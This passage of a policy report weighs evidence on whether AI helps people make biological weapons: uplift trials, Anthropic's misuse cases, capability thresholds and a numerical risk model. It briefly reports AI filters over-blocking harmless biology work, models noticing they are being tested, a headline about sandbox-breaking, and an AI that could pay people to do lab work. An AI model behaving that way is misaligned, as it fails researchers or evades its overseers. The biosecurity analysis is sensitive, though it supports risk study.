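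Those viruses infect bacteria, which researchers can grow and kill in enormous numbers, so they could test many designs quickly. Nobody could test a human pathogen that way without drawing attention. Someone hoping to cause extinction would need a design that worked as intended in the human population the first time, or would have to release several and hope that one did. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina is also cautious about the biology. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), she contrasts Ebola, which can kill up to 90% of patients but needs close contact to spread, with measles, which spreads extremely easily but has a much lower death rate. She writes that escaping this trade-off between lethality and ease of spread is not impossible, but very hard.

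Analysts who frame the threat as extinction also tend to overlook the gap between a terrible pandemic and the death of everyone. A pathogen could kill a large share of humanity and still leave hundreds of millions alive, because some people live on remote islands, immune systems differ, and people change their behaviour when they are frightened. Supporters can reply that a collapse of civilisation would be bad enough. That is true, but it is a different claim and needs different evidence. Sandbrink himself calls an attack with a pathogen designed for maximum harm unlikely, because few people want one and, even with AI, it would require new research with repeated rounds of testing.

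Repeated failures to escape the trade-off in harmless organisms would be evidence against the first version. No experiment with present tools can refute the second, because someone who expects superintelligence can always say that a future system will succeed where those tools fail. The prediction could still be right, but policymakers have to judge it mostly by how plausible superintelligence is and whether people could keep control of it, rather than by results from biology. Kaelber thinks the framing encourages unrealistic and destabilising responses.

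### Materials and skill as the bottleneck

Sceptics emphasise the practical difficulty of making and using biological weapons. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models does not regard AI as a fundamentally new threat. Scientists argued about publishing risky research for decades before chatbots existed, and search engines and automatic translation had already made sensitive procedures easier to find. He argues that AI speeds up the search, but that making a working virus still requires materials, equipment and technical knowledge that no chatbot can replace. The biologist François Belloux adds that people who want to kill have better options, because biological weapons are hard to direct and awkward to handle.

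In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the fullest academic case that the risk lies in the future and is not immediate. They describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data, a living agent, testing and finally release. Most research on language models concerns access to information, which comes early in the chain, and they found no study that measured how better information affects the later steps. They argue that design tools often perform poorly outside simulations and depend on data that is expensive to produce and frequently private. Still, they say that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible".

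An example with invented numbers shows both the strength and the limit of the chain argument. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, then a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and then a 10% chance of releasing the result effectively. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. An AI system that made every plan sound would raise it to only 0.2%, because nearly all attackers would still fail in the laboratory. That increase can fairly be called tiny, as a sceptic would say, or a doubling of the risk, as a worried analyst would say. If AI instead raised the chance of laboratory success from 2% to 10%, the overall chance would be 0.5%, five times the original. This is why so much of the dispute is about whether AI helps with laboratory work.

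The sceptical case is strongest against the claim that ordinary people can already make biological weapons with a chatbot, and applies less to people who have a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues themselves conclude that the risks from design tools mainly concern states and sophisticated users, which is close to what the Federation means by amplification. Belloux's point about motive is persuasive when applied to attackers with a political goal, but much less so for those who want to kill indiscriminately.

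A controlled trial in which AI made beginners markedly more successful at a full sequence of laboratory tasks would be good evidence against this framing. Proof that real plotters had used AI to get past a stage where earlier plots had failed would be even stronger, though governments might keep it secret.

### Replies to the sceptics

Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, responded to the claim that everything is already on the internet much as Sandbrink did. He told Transformer that a chatbot puts together pieces that most people would probably fail to find. This is a reasonable point about the time and frustration a chatbot could save, but it doesn't settle whether the person could then do the work.

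The two sides give similar numbers for how many people have the necessary skills. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that "only" 30,000 people in the world have the abilities and access to materials. One of their sources is Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, in which he warned that so many people had both. Kaelber likewise says that tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills to recover a virus, and that many laboratories have suitable facilities. The figure of 30,000 is more reassuring if the feared attacker is a random terrorist, who is unlikely to be among them, than if it is a disgruntled employee, who could be.

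Jason Kelly, who runs the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, has tried putting GPT-5 in charge of a laboratory. According to El Destape, the AI couldn't take control because the people working there refused to hand over the substances it asked for. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that an AI system could pay somebody to do the work, which she considers a more immediate threat than a machine acting alone. The refusal is an encouraging sign about the staff of a legitimate company, but in most of the scenarios that concern governments, the person in the laboratory wants the weapon.

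Whether AI can replace tacit knowledge is harder to resolve. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* calls such knowledge the missing factor in assessments of the risk. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that introducing genetic material into cells does not reliably produce a virus. The same article reports that models now do well on written troubleshooting questions. Tacit knowledge includes both the ability to diagnose a mistake and the manual skill to avoid repeating it, and models have made far more visible progress on diagnosis.

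The last reply is that the evidence dates quickly. Peppin and colleagues first published their review in December 2024, and most of the studies they examined tested models that are now several generations old. Their criticism of the studies' methods still holds, but their verdict on "current" models is out of date. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that the supply of attackers could also change, if economic upheaval leaves more people angry and automated laboratories require less competence from them. None of this shows that the bottleneck has gone, but sceptics and those who say it is disappearing both need new evidence every year or so.

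### The complaint about apathy and hyperbole

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) criticised the debate about AI and biological weapons. They listed headlines about whether chatbots could help build a bioweapon and how ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy. They then traced how a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT led to a news story in *Science*, then a stream of reports, and soon concern among presidents and prime ministers. They did not expect AI in its 2024 form to increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years.

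They argue that if such weapons were cheap and simple, more states and terrorist groups would have produced satisfactory ones. They also argue that while nuclear weapons use materials with predictable physical properties, living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so developers face a long period of trial and error. They therefore consider skill a greater obstacle than materials, whereas Bellamy does not rank one above the other. Finally, they object to planning exercises that concentrate on the worst case, such as the smallpox attack in the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, when real attacks by private groups have been as basic as putting salmonella on a salad bar.

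Lentzos and colleagues worry that AI will distract senior officials from other dangers and from the social and political reasons why people choose one weapon over another. They don't recommend ignoring AI, but want a structured assessment, which individual states, independent experts or a scientific body within the Biological Weapons Convention could carry out. The US State Department sponsored the article, so the critique comes from within the arms-control world rather than from opponents of regulation.

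The long record of failed attempts to build biological weapons shows that the work was difficult without AI, which almost nobody disputes, but not how difficult it will be with AI. The description of the AI risk as hypothetical is also dated, since Anthropic has now reported people seeking help with worrying research, though it has not shown that any of them was building a weapon.

### Older stories about AI and biology

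Policymakers usually had some idea of AI before they heard about biosecurity. Yong-Bee Lim of the Federation says that nobody can attend a meeting on AI without hearing Skynet mentioned, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In a paper for the Federation's 2025 meeting, he catalogues the narratives about AI and biosecurity.

The four frames about AI are an international race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. They come from *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers searched about 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and looked for words characteristic of each frame in the articles that mentioned AI. The race appeared 1,702 times, the world without work 688 times, the gold rush 670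 and killer robots 480. In 2020 the race appeared about as often as the other three together.

Only 2.6% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the four narratives. The "race" narrative included business competition as well as rivalry between countries, and more than a fifth of its appearances came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. The search ended two years before ChatGPT's release and did not cover biology. The study counted mentions of "existential risk" as part of the killer robots narrative, so its results don't show how common the fear of extinction was on its own.

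Lim describes three narratives about biology. The first is that the field is a growing source of existential risk, a view strengthened by arguments about risky experiments and COVID-19. The others present biology as a greener way to manufacture things and as an engine of economic growth. The Belfer report combines several of these narratives, describing a race against China, large medical and economic benefits, and a catastrophe to avoid. This mixture may appeal to legislators who already see technology as a contest. But Imbrie and colleagues warned that if the media settled on the language of competition, countries might find it harder to cooperate on standards and safety testing. Lim worries that these narratives focus on what technology can do. He thinks intentions matter as much, and would track changes in military doctrine and social norms as well as model performance.

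### One finding, five briefings

Suppose a developer gives a new model descriptions of 100 failed but harmless laboratory experiments. The model finds the cause of 80 failures, while experienced biologists find 50 on average. Nobody has tested whether a beginner could act on the model's advice. The table shows how a supporter of each framing might honestly describe this result to a legislator.

| Framing | What the legislator might hear | What the test leaves open |
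|---|---|---|
| Lower barriers, higher ceiling | Beginners can now get help that used to come only from a mentor, and experts can work faster. | Whether a beginner could describe the problem accurately or carry out the solution |
| National security | A hostile state's scientists could solve problems sooner, and rival countries will soon have models as good as this. | Whether any state wants such a weapon, and whether its scientists needed the help |
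| One more source of pandemics | The model will speed up vaccine research as well as misuse, so prepare for outbreaks from any cause. | Which of the two effects is larger |
| Human extinction | AI has overtaken experts at a central research skill, and a later system may use it to perfect something nature never produced. | Whether skill at explaining failures leads to skill at designing new pathogens |
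| Materials and skill | The model passed a written test. It can't supply a laboratory, materials or practised hands. | Whether troubleshooting was the step that had been stopping people |

CNAS singled out AI help with troubleshooting experiments as a concern because it shortens the cycle of designing, building and testing. Peppin and colleagues also mention it as a possible danger, supported by very few studies.

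Each of the five descriptions adds an assumption that the developer did not test, though none is false. Beginners rarely have a clear written account of what went wrong in an experiment, so even the modest claim about mentors goes beyond the result. The most useful next step would be an uplift trial with beginners in a real laboratory, which would help a legislator choose between the first row and the last. It would provide almost no evidence about whether a foreign government wants biological weapons or what a superintelligent system might do.

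## What evidence is there that AI helps people do dangerous biology?

Researchers have run one large uplift trial in a real laboratory, with 153 beginners over eight weeks. Trials like that are slow, so most of the evidence comes from quicker methods, such as giving a model exam questions or asking people to write a plan with its help. These methods test what a model knows and whether people can get that knowledge out of it, but not whether anyone could then do the laboratory work.

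### Exam questions and written plans

Two experiments from January 2024 found that AI helped little or not at all. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Experts judged both groups' plans about equally workable. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI (2024) tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but these differences could have been due to chance. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's chatbots dated from the summer of 2023, and some refused to help.

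The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, made the evidence look more worrying. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, many of which people learn about from a supervisor and seldom find in a textbook. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers score only if they pick all the correct ones and no others. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and outperformed 94% of them.

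The virologists' score of 22% understates their ability at work, because the marking is harsh and in a laboratory they can repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. But the model was given the same test, and its result weakens the argument that good troubleshooting advice has to come from a mentor. The result is weaker evidence about beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that experts write such questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask. Models also don't always outscore experts. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 44% on a test of troubleshooting written procedures, against 54% for experts.

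*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could get these answers from the models. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds attempted longer tasks on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

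They also did worse than the models alone. A novice who copies a model's answer can score highly without understanding any of it. This is one reason *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for uplift studies to test people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people planned whole attacks, a harder task than answering questions. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They played an attacker who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with a model from the start, and others planned without one and then used it to revise their work.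 Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field, the model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's on one measure, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

AI also helps experts, at least with written plans. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates who used Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Graders didn't consider any of the plans fully workable.

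### Beginners in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

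The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

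Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

A result like this could mean that AI doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to tell. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power, assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Even the more pessimistic forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the actual power was much lower. If language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled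 the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The Active Site trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a safety study should have 95% power to detect the smallest improvement worth worrying about, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold improvement from the models of mid-2025 is very unlikely, but a doubling is still quite possible.

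The secondary results lean towards AI helping a little. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. This second result should be treated with some caution, because the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups, and a study that makes many comparisons will often find a significant difference by chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

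Hong and colleagues then divided the later tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of them were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler measurement exercises. They estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

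The participants' records help explain why high exam scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

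Sceptics can fairly cite YouTube as a sign that beginners need to watch somebody do the work. The wrong DNA sequences are a different problem, because the models gave incorrect information rather than failing to teach a manual skill. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention one specialised system that already does.

The internet group's success at cell culture is also a problem for sceptics. The organisers had expected tacit knowledge to make the task difficult, yet more than half of the group managed it without a teacher or a chatbot, and five people completed all three core tasks. But the participants had a stocked laboratory with the equipment already set up, the organisers had simplified some of the work, and the tasks were separate. A real attacker would have to buy supplies, set up equipment and do the full work as a single project, probably in secret.

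The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report on bioterrorism, is one of the trial's senior authors.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck,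 which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The study's observations are more useful than its count. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI helps, because they will rarely have enough participants for statistical significance. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released since.

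### Viruses designed by AI

Trials with beginners provide almost no evidence about whether AI lets experts do something new. The best-known evidence on that comes from researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, who announced in September 2025 that they had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team had based its designs on. Doctors might one day use this approach against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

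The experiment showed that a biological design tool could write a complete, working genome. That genome was very short, at about 5,400 letters of DNA, while a coronavirus genome is more than five times as long. The team had no comparison group of equally skilled scientists working without AI, so the 16 successes do not measure uplift. The developers of the Evo models had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data.

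Some AI agents can operate biological tools like Evo for a user. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each separately.

### What Anthropic found its users doing

The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show what some people were already trying to do with AI, rather than what people can do when an experimenter asks them to try. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about biological weapons.

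Three of the cases concerned viruses and two toxins. The people involved were working scientists, some of them on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. They often wanted ordinary research help, such as planning studies, analysing data and writing grant applications. This help could have contributed to vaccines or medicines as well as weapons.

The amount of help varied widely. One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters limited this researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not stop it, partly because the proposal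 focused on weakening the virus. The filters also did little in the two toxin cases, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons and these users were experts working on new compounds.

The disclosure is good evidence that scientists doing sensitive research want to use advanced AI, and that some will hide where they are to get it, but it is poor evidence of uplift because Anthropic had no comparison group. A scientist who could have written the same application unaided saved time but gained no new ability. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases it disclosed are not evidence of an imminent threat.

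Some of the coverage confused the cases with Anthropic's tests of models. In *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, CBS News reported the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but cannot show that anyone would use it for weapons. Anthropic had written this about the tests, and it offered the cases because tests can't show how people use AI in the real world.

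Anthropic concludes that filters alone are not enough and that companies should check who uses their most capable biology models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wants only trusted researchers to have access, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

### How developers turn evidence into decisions

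A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold but had not established that it was.

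In one of Anthropic's tests, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The following month, Active Site began giving beginners in its laboratory Opus 4 and other models. The two results are compatible, because a person can write a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

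OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning more help than the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI first applied the level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It too said that it was taking a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. A developer can switch on safeguards like these without having proved that its model can help make a weapon, and waiting for proof could mean acting only after somebody had made one.

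Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records a change to the CB-2 threshold. In September, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of its new models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. There it judged that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty about CB-2.

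Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 in November for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of one exercise in which participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an exercise with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small change was.

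Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier system card, the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on simple pass marks and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets the company consider evidence that no single test captures, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has applied its own rules consistently.

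The decisions hinder ordinary biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August because it had been stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, but it still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

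### Better information and finished work

The CB-1 and "High" thresholds are about whether somebody could make a weapon, but most of the evidence is about whether they could get good information. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, faced this problem when they tried to turn companies' thresholds into common standards that outsiders could check. They proposed illustrative figures for cyberattacks and a measurable limit for AI that automates AI research, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support a number.

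Part of the reason is that cyberattacks are easier to study. Researchers have records of many real incidents and can let an AI system attack a practice network from beginning to end. Biological attacks are rare, and nobody can ethically rehearse a complete one. Company reports do not make up for the missing evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

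The table compares results using the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The range for Los Alamos is a rough calculation from the number of people who succeeded.

| Study | What novices did | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer-based tasks | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
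| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory project, first attempt | 3 | About 0.5 to 20 |
| Hong and colleagues, main result | Three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The studies used different models and measures, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Still, the written result is clearly above 1, and all three laboratory ranges include 1. When success is rare, a few successes more or less can also change the ratio a lot. If two people in Active Site's internet group had completed the core tasks instead of five, the same four successes with AI would have produced a ratio of about 2, which could have been reported as AI doubling the danger. If nobody had succeeded without AI, the ratio would have been infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as evidence that AI had given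 people an entirely new ability, which seems too strong when a handful of successes could be luck.

### Why the studies lag behind the models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Participants had about two weeks left when GPT-5 came out and four days left when Claude Opus 4.1 arrived, so the trial mostly tested older models. Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025, about a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1. A policymaker who reads either paper at the end of 2026 is learning about models that developers have replaced several times.

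Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Organisers have to get ethical approval, recruit beginners, teach them to work safely and supervise them for weeks. Afterwards, they may need advice on whether publishing the results would help an attacker. Active Site had biosecurity, virology and national security experts review its paper before publication. Exams take far less time, so developers can run them on every new model, which is partly why exam results influence release decisions so much.

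Vaccaro and colleagues propose using models' exam scores to predict the results of human trials. Researchers would use past trials to work out how changes in several exam scores related to changes in uplift. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone, and run another human trial when the estimate passed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but it needs a good number of past trials, and biology has very few. In the largest one, models with excellent exam scores gave little or no measurable help with the complete task.

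Exam scores also leave out changes in how people use AI. The participants in 2025 had four hours of training and mostly typed questions into a chatbot. Someone with more practice, or with a system that can run specialised software, might get much more out of a model of the same ability. Testing is also becoming harder. Among recent Claude models, the two 5.2 versions were the most likely to remark that they might be taking a test, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use.

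The obvious way to update the evidence would be to repeat the Active Site trial with the models of late 2026, but the organisers would need help from the AI companies. The public version of Fable 5.2 passes most biology research tasks to a weaker model, so a trial using it would partly measure Anthropic's filters. The trial could measure how much the model itself helps beginners only if Anthropic gave participants a version without those filters.

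## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of deaths?

If a future trial found that AI helped ten more beginners in every hundred to make a virus, a government would want to know how much more likely an epidemic had become. No laboratory trial can measure that, because it also depends on how many people would try, whether anyone would stop them, and whether the virus would spread.

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating, in numbers, how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed it for systems whose parts fail at measurable rates. Analysts later applied it to terrorism, often by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI uses a longer version of this formula for epidemics caused deliberately by individuals or groups of up to five people.

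### The six parameters

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups: biologists whose PhDs involved laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and everyone else. The table shows his baseline values, before any new help from AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of this type | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
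| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the operational obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The numbers of people are among the best-supported figures in the model. Righetti started with US degree statistics, adjusted for skills that go out of date, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to a global figure.

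The share with the skill is much less certain. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even biologists with PhDs would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He checked this against research on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If he is right, few attackers would keep trying long enough to learn the slow way, so AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

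The operational factor covers everything a trial in a well-equipped laboratory leaves out, such as getting materials, setting up a workspace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti compared success rates for several kinds of crime. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Two of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Beginners who had already made a virus would probably be unusually capable, so he estimated a higher operational success rate for them than for beginners in general.

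He estimated the share who would try by counting past cases of people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, then comparing the result with rates of other rare violence. He gave biologists a rate ten times that of STEM graduates, partly because they are more likely to think of the idea and to believe it would work.

Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths, by multiplying three judgements of probability: that some known virus design could cause one (40%), that the attacker would pick it (50%) and that the outbreak would take off (80%). The result is 16%, which he rounds to about 20%. He withholds most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. The estimate of the death toll comes from natural epidemics, for which there is plenty of data.

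### Multiplying the baseline values

About 20,000 biologists with PhDs (150,000 × 20% × 67%) could make a virus and get as far as using it. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the expected number of capable attempts is 0.006 a year. A fifth of those would become epidemics, so the annual chance of one is about 0.12%. The same steps give the following results for the other groups.

| Group | People who could do it | Capable attempts per year | Annual chance of an epidemic |
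|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 0.0060 | 0.12% |
| STEM graduates | 66,000 | 0.0020 | 0.04% |
| Others | 66,000 | 0.0007 | 0.01% |
| Total | 152,000 | 0.0087 | 0.17% |

That is about one capable attempt every 115 years and one epidemic every 580 years. Biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model.

The operational row in Righetti's summary table is a success rate, as his detailed discussion shows, but he labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Read literally, the label would mean that the police stop two-thirds of the experts but only a third of the amateurs. Both readings happen to give a total of about 0.17%, so the total does not reveal the mistake, but the literal reading would make STEM graduates, rather than biologists with PhDs, the largest source of risk today.

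The report also gives three different success rates for beginners: 33% in the summary table, 26% in the table for this parameter and 50% in the accompanying text. The choice of rate hardly matters at baseline, since the total stays between 0.16% and 0.20%.

### Why the simulation gives a different answer

Multiplying the values in the table gives a baseline of 0.17% a year. Righetti reports 0.15% because he gave each parameter a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The median result was 0.15%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 1.4%.

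The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. His range for the toll of an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Half of the draws from that range fall below about a million if they follow the lopsided distribution he uses for most parameters. The 2.5 million in the table is closer to the average, which a few very large epidemics raise. A product that mixes averages with medians will not match the simulation's median.

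The figure of 2,000 "expected deaths" a year is the median of the simulated estimates, although in statistics an expected value is an average. A rough calculation from the reported range puts the average at about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. Neither figure is wrong. The median is less sensitive to extreme assumptions, while the average gives full weight to the small chance that the risk is far higher than the median estimate, which is usually why people worry about catastrophes.

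### What a positive trial would change

Righetti's main AI scenario begins with two test results. In a randomised trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. In a separate exercise, STEM graduates write attack plans with AI's help, and a panel of security experts scores the plans 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

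The trial result raises STEM graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. Righetti then assumes that an AI system this good would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. The table adds these changes one at a time, using the point values.

| Change | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
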